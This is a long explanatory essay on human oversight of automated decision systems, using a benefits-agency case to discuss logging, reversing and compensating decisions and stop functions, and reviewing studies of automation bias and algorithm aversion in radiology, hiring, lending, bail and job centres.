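Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide to human oversight that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the one the responsible person finally took. Comparing the two shows how often overseers disagree with the system, but not why. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), a design for reviewing AI-written descriptions of data, requires every intervention to be recorded with the reason for it, the reviewer's name, and the model and prompt versions. It also proposes an append-only log, where database users can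 add entries but not change or delete them.

The AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions will not be enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes also recording how people oversaw the system and who was responsible for the final decision.

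Recording the reason for a cancellation helps the agency fix the system as well as account for its decisions. If the reviewer writes "wages belong to another person, confirmed by the bakery", the agency knows that the fault was in how it matched tax numbers, not in its rule about wages. With only "cancelled" on file, someone has to investigate the case again to find out what to fix.

### A list of what followed

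Database researchers worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considers a transaction that a system completed correctly but later turned out to be a mistake. It calls any transaction that has read the first one's results a dependent transaction. In its example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop has to decide whether to undo each.

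The agency needs the same kind of list for every significant decision. The simplest method is to number each decision and record, with every later action, the numbers of the decisions it relied on. The debt notice and the housing referral would both carry the number of the stoppage, so the reviewer could find them with one search. Reconstructing these links afterwards is much harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, found that most of the systems it covered could not identify all the decisions they would have to repair after acting on a bad record.

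A search should also work in the other direction, from a faulty fact to all the decisions that used it. If the bakery's clerk mistyped one number, the warehouse worker may be the only person harmed, but if its payroll software shifted a whole column, the search might find dozens of people, most of whom have not complained.

The agency's list covers only its own systems, so it shows that the housing office received a referral but not that the office wrote to a landlord.

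### Reversible, compensable and irreversible steps

The reviewer then needs to handle each item on the list separately. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action exactly undoes it, compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring about an acceptable result, and irreversible if no such action exists or the cost would be prohibitive. The idea of compensation goes back at least to *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which proposed breaking a long database operation into smaller transactions and running compensating ones if the operation could not finish.

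Few steps are fully reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person undoing the step must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The stoppage met all three conditions until 28 September, when the referral went to the housing office.

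Even inside the agency, restoring an old copy of the warehouse worker's file would be a mistake. Restoring the version from 21 September would delete the new phone number she gave when she asked for the review. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on text files that someone else had edited after an AI agent changed them. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edits in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when it and the later edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

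The agency's staff should therefore write a compensating action for each kind of step before the system goes live. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software engineers, advises recording, as the original operation runs, how to undo each step. It warns that undoing a step can also fail, so the software should track its progress and alert a person if repeated attempts do not work. Repeating an action should also do no further harm. Otherwise, a lost connection could cause the agency to pay the arrears twice and then send her another debt notice.

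| What happened | Class | What the agency does after cancelling | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her status changed to "stopped" | Reversible within the agency | Restores her status and keeps later updates to her file | A record of the mistake |
| She missed the payment of 2 October | Compensable | Pays the arrears by 15 October and refunds the bank's charge for a bounced rent payment | Up to 13 days without the money |
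| The debt notice went out | Compensable | Withdraws the debt and tells her in writing | The distress, and anything she borrowed or sold to pay it |
| The housing office cut its contribution | Compensable with the office's help | Corrects the referral and checks that the office has paid the difference | Late rent on her record, unless the landlord removes it |
| The landlord learned that she had lost support | Irreversible | Asks the housing office to send the landlord a correction | What the landlord knows, and any decision already made |

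The reviewer's screen should show these differences. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for AI agents that operate ordinary software, recommends a preview that marks the effects an undo command cannot repair. If the screen showed only "decision cancelled", the reviewer would have no reason to phone the housing office.

### Telling outside bodies

In a useful correction, the agency identifies the referral of 28 September, explains the error, and asks the housing office to restore its contribution from the date of the cut. If the agency only asked the office to disregard the referral, the office would have to work out what to do. The agency also asks what else the office did and whom it told, which is how the agency would learn about the landlord.

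The agency should settle these arrangements when it first agrees to share data. The agreement should name a contact at each body, set a deadline for acting on corrections, and require the receiving body to pass them on to anyone it has informed. If the housing office does not confirm within two working days that it has restored the money, an agency employee should phone, because a receipt from the office's mail server shows only that the message arrived.

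Putting the steps in the right order can also reduce the damage. Microsoft advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded. The agency stopped the benefit and then let the debt notice and the referral follow automatically, although neither was urgent. It could have held both until the claimant had replied or an employee had spoken to her. The housing office might have overpaid for a few weeks, but the landlord would never have received the letter.

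### Why irreversible steps need checks beforehand

If the landlord has already let the warehouse worker's flat to someone else, the worker can't get it back, even with a perfect record and a fast reviewer. The only protection is a check before the decision takes effect, either by a person or by a simple automatic comparison like the one HMRC postponed.

AESIA reaches a similar conclusion. Its guide does not particularly recommend letting high-risk systems act first and reversing their decisions later, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, a system proposes how much aid to give poor families, and the guide says an official should validate every amount. This is stricter than necessary for a generous award that the agency giving the aid could safely correct, but it is right for a refusal that may cause a family to lose its home.

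To apply the rule, someone has to sort the steps in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would classify every action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when an organisation sets its policies, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that AI agents use, and one of them then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 tools he rated, he agreed with the draft on 75, judged 67 harder to undo and six easier. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so these figures do not measure how often the draft was wrong, but they suggest that first drafts tend to overstate how easily actions can be undone. The agency should ask a housing adviser or a debt counsellor to go through its list, since they see what happens to people after the letter arrives.

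### Stopping the whole system

If the agency discovers that payroll errors are affecting many claimants, it needs to use the stop function as well as cancel decisions. AESIA says every high-risk system, whatever its level of autonomy, must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and the guide combines this with a business continuity plan for restoring the service.

Switching off the program that makes the decisions is not enough. Letters may be waiting at the printer, and the debt program may still be working through last night's list. For the benefits agency, a safe state would mean the following:

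- People who already receive support continue to receive it.
- No refusal, stoppage, debt notice or referral leaves the agency, including those already in a queue.
- Holding periods stop running, so no decision takes effect just because time has passed.
- New applications go to staff, who start with people who have no other income.

The agency must also decide who can order a stop and on what grounds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that the conditions for an automatic halt are a policy decision that developers should not make alone. The halt it describes preserves the system's state for investigation and creates its own log entry. The agency might set the system to halt after five cancellations on the same ground within a week.

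The hardest part of stopping the system is finding people to do its work. If a caseworker needs half an hour to decide an application without the system, she can decide 16 in an eight-hour day, so the agency's 400 daily decisions would take 25 caseworkers. If a manager with only four available stopped the system, the backlog would grow by 336 cases a day. That harm would be certain and visible by the evening, whereas the claimants harmed by leaving the system running would be scattered and might never complain. Most managers would probably wait for more evidence before stopping it.

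An organisation can be late to stop a process even when stopping is easy. HMRC became aware around the middle of October 2025 that its Child Benefit exercise needed action, but it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop until the end of the month. Stopping required no replacement staff, because families keep receiving Child Benefit when nobody opens an enquiry. The work came from the cases that were already open. HMRC set up a dedicated team for calls from claimants and handled more than 22,500 calls between August and February.

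A stop is easier to use if it can be partial. The agency could halt only refusals, or only decisions that depend on payroll data, and let the system keep granting clear claims. Seven caseworkers could take over about 100 refusals a day. The agency could keep them in practice by having them decide some cases without the system every day. Provisional payments to applicants during a stop would give staff time to catch up.

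### Signs that cancellations do not last

The most common sign that a cancellation has failed is that the decision returns at the next automated run. Correcting the agency's copy of the warehouse worker's data does not prevent this if the bakery's next payroll report overwrites the correction. The reviewer needs to be able to put a block on her file so that the system ignores those wages until the bakery confirms the correction. A monthly search for people who received the same decision on the same ground within 90 days of a cancellation would find these failures.

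Empty or identical reasons in the log are another bad sign. If staff enter "reviewed" as the reason for 40 cancellations in a row, the agency can count its mistakes but can't learn from them. Missing dates cause a similar problem. HMRC had no data on how long it took to reinstate payments, so it could not give the National Audit Office an average or show whether its improvements had made the process faster for claimants.

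Partners who keep acting on the old result are the hardest to detect, because the agency's own files look correct. The claimant may be the first to notice, when the housing office sends another reduced payment. Once a month, the agency could ask each partner for a list of the people it treats as having lost support, and check that list against the agency's own record of cancelled decisions.

The agency can look for all these failures before they affect anyone. AESIA suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, for use only in a test environment, that produces wrong outputs to see whether staff notice them. The agency could let one of these errors pass and generate a debt notice and a referral in test copies of the connected systems, and then cancel it. Two weeks and one payroll run later, an employee should check every system for anything that still treats the claimant as employed.

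## How well people catch wrong machine decisions

A forced-error test shows whether the staff of one agency notice wrong outputs. Researchers have run similar tests on radiologists and other doctors, given recruiters and loan officers biased advice, and studied the records of judges who overruled an algorithm. Two rates help compare the results. The detection rate is the share of wrong machine decisions that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones that they change.

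Suppose that 5 of the benefits agency's 100 daily refusals are wrong. An overseer with a detection rate of 40% corrects two of them. If her false-override rate is 5%, she also grants support to almost five of the 95 people whom the system rightly refused, so the number of wrong decisions rises from five to nearly eight. If e is the share of machine decisions that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

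e × d > (1 − e) × f

If 5% of refusals are wrong, the detection rate must be more than 19 times the false-override rate for overrides to reduce the total number of errors. If only 1% are wrong, it must be more than 99 times as high. The agency might reasonably accept more errors in total, because a wrong refusal can make someone lose her home while a wrong grant costs the agency money, but it should make that choice knowingly.

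### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues under which automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An overseer makes a commission error by approving the warehouse worker's refusal because the screen shows "employed". If the system marks doubtful files for attention, an overseer makes an omission error by never opening her file because it has no mark.

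*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

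These numbers don't transfer directly to a hospital. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong three times in ten. The comparison is also with good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that good advice gives. Other experiments have found smaller effects. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

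Omission errors are harder to study, because the researcher has to show that people would have found the problem on their own. Taib, Partridge and colleagues did this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms from 60 cases, including 14 cancers that a commercial AI tool had missed, first without AI and then six weeks later with the tool. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

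The readers also looked slightly less at these cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change is probably too small to explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the right spot but decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't flagged it.

False alarms did less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases the tool had wrongly marked when they used it, but only 21% when they worked without it. The tool's marks on one of these cases had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been worried. This was a pilot study with ten readers, and two thirds of its cases were cancers, a far higher share than in a screening clinic. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, an agency takes a risk by having its overseers check only the files its system marks as doubtful.

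Knowing about AI does not seem to protect people from its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors who had received AI training diagnosed cases with a chatbot's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%, while those whose recommendations were error-free scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which explanations helped only a little. Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and about nine with them.

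### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Experiments that focus on wrong advice reveal little about the balance between harm and help. Wang, Ding and colleagues measured both in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023). Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, with the order assigned to each clinician at random. The correct diagnosis came from surgery or, for patients who had not had surgery, from a panel of three senior doctors.

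The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. With AI, they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis, which Wang and colleagues attribute to automation bias. In 833 other readings, a correct AI diagnosis led a clinician to correct a mistake.

The study's counts also show how often the clinicians were right when the AI was wrong:

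| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis right (91% of readings) | 88% right | 99% right |
| AI diagnosis wrong (9% of readings) | 77% right | 67% right |
| All readings | 87% right | 96% right |

The detection rate was 67%, ten percentage points lower than when the same people worked without advice. The false-override rate was under 1%, so review removed far more errors than it added. Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and better than the AI alone, which was right 91% of the time.

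The 45.5% figure sounds worse than it is because it is a share of 290 mistakes, while the clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes without AI. It probably also includes some ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes change their minds when they read the same scan twice. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong, which automation bias can't explain.

All the clinicians interviewed after the test denied that the AI had misled them. The researchers had warned everyone beforehand not to rely on diagnoses marked as low-confidence, but most of the damage from wrong advice came from those diagnoses. An overseer's assurance that she thinks for herself is therefore weak evidence that she does, even if she is sincere.

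The test was also easier than clinical work, because the clinicians had one injury to look for and no patients waiting. Two of the researchers work for the company that helped develop the AI. But *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a 2026 study, found a similar mixture of help and harm when doctors used written scan reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. A language model helped junior doctors cut their most common mistake from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong. Most of those 33 involved borderline cases or ambiguous reports.

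### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

An overseer can also err by rejecting good advice, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both tendencies in an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

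In February 2023, researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany complete two tasks. One task, adding up numbers for five minutes, stood in for doing a job. In the other, which stood in for repaying a bank, participants received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans, while the "fair" models left out both details.

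That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each participant according to how well one of the applicants that person chose had performed.

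The professionals did not follow the system's advice very often, and they followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

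Two statements in the Commission's summaries are accurate but easy to misread. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the AI was programmed for fairness, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that they obeyed the AI.

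Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. With a fair model the gender gap disappeared, and with a generic one it turned into discrimination against women. The generic models also produced discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not remove the existing nationality bias. An organisation therefore can't assume that overseers who often override a biased system are neutralising its bias. They may be rejecting advice more or less regardless of whether it is biased, which leaves part of the bias in place.

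The professionals' own preferences also mattered, about equally with and without AI. One of the paper's conclusions, that people overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, is less striking than it sounds, because they would have favoured those candidates anyway.

Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about oversight in general. First, the payment rewarded picking strong performers, so nobody had a financial reason to correct discrimination. That may be realistic, since the 13 professionals in follow-up interviews and workshops saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. Second, the professionals saw only the details that the generic models used. They couldn't phone a former employer or ask an applicant a question, so they had little chance to discover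 that the system was wrong about someone.

### Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

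The study measured gender balance with a parity ratio, where 0.8 means that recruiters contacted women at 80% of the rate at which they contacted men, relative to the number of CVs from each. When recruiters skipped the AI's list and searched by themselves, the ratio was 0.813. If Jobindex had contacted only the AI's top recommendations, it would have been 0.699. When recruiters looked at the list and then added candidates of their own, it was 0.854, the closest of the three to parity.

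Most of the improvement came from the recruiters' own searches. The candidates they chose from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, which was higher than the list's ratio but lower than the ratio for candidates chosen by recruiters who had ignored the list. The candidates they added afterwards had a ratio of 0.876. An overseer who could only accept or reject the AI's suggestions would have corrected less of the imbalance.

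It is less certain that seeing the list caused the better searches. Recruiters chose whether to use the AI for each vacancy, partly based on the industry and how hard the job looked to fill. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so it depends on which jobs are on offer. Recruiters may have used the list more for jobs that attract women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. That is possible, but Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters could have guessed gender only from a candidate's career. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company does not know whom the employers eventually hired.

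Still, these were professionals doing their normal work for more than two years, and they partly corrected a biased system without being told to. No one would have expected this from the Commission's experiment alone.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Field evidence from American courts is less encouraging. Before a trial, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant. Many judges see a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode the score's recommendation.

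Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't be blamed for more missed court dates just because she released more people. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the results of lenient judges to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

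Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked the cases at random.

These two groups of judges overrode the score about equally often and in similar cases, but they seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in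 law enforcement, but both groups had similar years of experience.

Judges' exposure to blame affects when they follow an algorithm's recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges who can point to the recommendation face less blame if the defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

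I would be cautious about applying the 90% figure to a benefits agency. Bail judges forecast behaviour, and algorithms that draw on thousands of past cases have an advantage at that. An overseer at a benefits agency can check in a few minutes whether the warehouse worker has a job. The bail results are a better guide to systems that predict who will commit fraud or default on a loan. Angelova and colleagues also cite earlier research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation made worse hires.

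### Why Polish job centres seldom corrected the computer

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used an automated system to decide how much help each unemployed person could get. Staff interviewed each person using a computer, and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total placed the person in one of three profiles. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 33% of unemployed people were in the third profile, which limited the help they could expect. It also reports that the rules made it difficult to change a profile.

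In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Yet staff were reluctant to override it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on interviews, documents and statistics, and traces this reluctance to policy and to conditions in the job centres, including electronic surveillance, management and who would be responsible for the decision. It also reports that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk can change the result by recording an answer with the desired profile in mind, which leaves no override in the statistics.

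Automation bias is therefore only one possible reason for a low override rate. The system may be right, the staff may trust it too much, or they may know it is wrong but be unwilling or unable to challenge it openly. The Polish clerks were already sceptical, so training them to be more sceptical would have done little.

Automation bias is hard to prove in a dispute. To show that an overseer deferred too much to a machine, someone has to know what she should have decided. Surgery can show whether a ligament was torn, but people may disagree about what a fair hiring decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove such bias for now. A claimant in an ordinary benefits dispute probably can't afford an expert.

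### Do people and machines decide better together?

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. According to a summary by Wilson and colleagues, people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together led to gains in creating things, such as text, but losses in making decisions. It also tended to lead to gains when the person was better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

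The condition at the start of this section helps explain that last pattern. As a machine makes fewer errors, reviewers have fewer to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn. Wilson and colleagues warn that better models may therefore lead to worse results when people and AI systems work together. AI systems have improved a great deal since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, so the average they found is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem they identified has probably grown.

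The comparison was demanding, because a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. That improvement is what matters to an organisation that is not prepared to let the AI decide. The bail judges fit the pattern, since most of them made the algorithm's results worse. The Jobindex results also fit it, as the recruiters' lists were more balanced than the AI's and the combination was the most balanced.

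The knee study, which predates the meta-analysis, does not fit this pattern. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician working alone, but the two together were more accurate than either. One likely reason is that the clinicians also saw each patient's medical history, while the AI had only the scan. The best bail judges also seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals had no extra facts, and pairing a person with an AI did not raise earnings compared with the person alone.

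Most bail judges had information the system lacked and used it badly, so extra information is not enough. But an overseer who sees only what the system saw, and has less time to consider it, has little basis for correcting the system's decisions.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues) that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence is against it. An agency can therefore adopt a flawed system, assign someone to check it, and appear to have dealt with the flaws. When the system harms someone, the agency can blame the checker. On this argument, a weak oversight rule is worse than none, because without the rule the agency would have to defend the system.

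Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public could then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The Polish job centres fit the argument well, since staff who had little faith in the system were still reluctant to override it. A requirement to test the oversight first might have exposed the problem before the system limited anyone's help. It would also delay systems, including those that would help people. An agency that shows its overseers catch few errors may also use the result to argue for removing them and keeping the system, which Green does not intend. British law now allows agencies to make many significant decisions without human overseers, as long as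 they offer a review afterwards.

Wilson and colleagues call the misuse of oversight language "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The researchers think the law has encouraged it. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved in theirs. The researchers advise anyone who reads that a system has a human in the loop to ask what effect that person has on decisions and whether there is evidence for it.

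Their essay contains no new measurements and takes its evidence about performance from Green and from Vaccaro and colleagues. It is most useful as advice to buyers. The question about evidence helps them distinguish suppliers that have tested their reviewers, and can give a detection rate, from those that have only added an approval button.

### What the defenders can answer

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight as a way to make decisions fairer. Besides the familiar arguments about mistakes and responsibility, they argue that a person can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. They accept that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack time and knowledge, but argue that having the extra safeguard still seems preferable. They criticise the AI Act for only partly supporting these aims, because it contains little guidance on how organisations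 should arrange oversight.

"Still seems preferable" does little to answer Green's doubt that the safeguard works. The argument from responsibility is also incomplete, since it is unfair to hold someone responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. The example of empathy is stronger. A teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and learns that the student has a learning disability or is caring for siblings at home. The teacher's sympathy helps the student, but so does the conversation, which reveals a fact that no exam score contained.

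The experiments support the defenders better than their general arguments do. The clinicians in the knee study caught two thirds of the AI's errors and hardly ever replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The Danish recruiters improved on a biased list when they were free to search beyond it. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on screening job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output. The results suggest that both the software and the organisation influence how much people check. It is less clear which remedies work best, because the reviews that *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed in 2026 mostly recommended remedies without evaluating them.

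I think this evidence refutes the broad claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it strengthens the case for Green's proposal. If oversight works for knee scans and usually fails for bail, an agency can't know whether it will work for benefits without testing it there.

Nearly all these studies tested people who checked a machine's output before anyone had complained, and none measured how often reviewers reach the right result after hearing from the affected person. Those reviewers start with an advantage over the professionals in the Commission's experiment, because a complaint often contains the fact that the system lacked. The warehouse worker, for example, can tell the reviewer that the April payment was for unused holiday.

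## Choosing, equipping and protecting the overseers

Learning that the April payment was for unused holiday helps only if the reviewer is allowed to act on it, understands why it matters, is alert enough to take it in, and wants to get the case right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out these four conditions for anyone who oversees an AI system, and calls them causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer needs all four, but how much of each depends on the harm a mistake could cause.

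| Condition | What the organisation must supply | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Permission to override, cancel and stop, and controls that work | Managers reverse overrides, or overrides never reach the affected person |
| Epistemic access | The facts behind each output, the system's known weaknesses, and time to read | Overseers cannot say what the system tends to get wrong |
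| Self-control | Shifts and caseloads that let people stay attentive | Overrides become rarer late in the day, though the cases are similar |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and career rules that reward catching mistakes | Staff disagree with the system in private and approve its outputs anyway |

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which cover most of the first three rows. The article does not mention overseers' incentives.

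### Power to change the outcome

An overseer has causal power if she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, she may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider may be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which the person's actions have no effect.

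Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested the effects of narrowing an overseer's options. They had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject all the available ones. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out the unsafe ones for others, leaving four, two or one.

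As expected, people left with only the correct action decided fastest and most accurately. In the last situation, however, every action led to a crash, and afterwards the one-action group felt less responsible than the others. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

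Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but acknowledge that accuracy improved only when no choice remained. If a system is reliable enough to justify leaving only one option, an overseer with a single button adds little except someone to blame. The participants probably had little experience with drones and faced no real consequences. The AI also never greyed out a good option while leaving a bad one, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice if it did.

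At the benefits agency, a screen that offers only "approve" and "return to queue" gives the overseer no real way to overturn a refusal if the system just refuses the returned claim again. She needs a button that grants the claim and triggers payment without a manager's signature.

### Knowledge of the case and the system

Overseers don't need perfect knowledge, but they must know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Expertise in the subject helps, though a moderate amount may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which moderately experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 81.3% of the time when the suggestion they were given was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. They did hardly better than beginners, and only very experienced radiologists did noticeably better when the suggestion was wrong. Agencies should therefore be cautious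 about giving this job to recent recruits.

Overseers who see the system's answer first tend to notice the facts that support it. One remedy is to require them to record their own judgement before they see the system's.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it misleading. Some trainees judged each scenario before seeing the advice, and others saw the advice first. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke up but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first gave the right final answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the others. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%,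 a difference that could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first.

An earlier experiment is less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% got this case right at first, but only 43.2% did after they saw the assessment and could confirm or modify it. That was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the assessment from the start. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright. Most of those who got the case wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

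The two experiments had different final steps, which may explain part of the gap. Yan asked the trainees for their own final answer, while Agudo and colleagues showed people the AI's assessment and asked them to confirm or modify it. They copied that screen from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials probably don't know the 18% figure, because the system doesn't display it.

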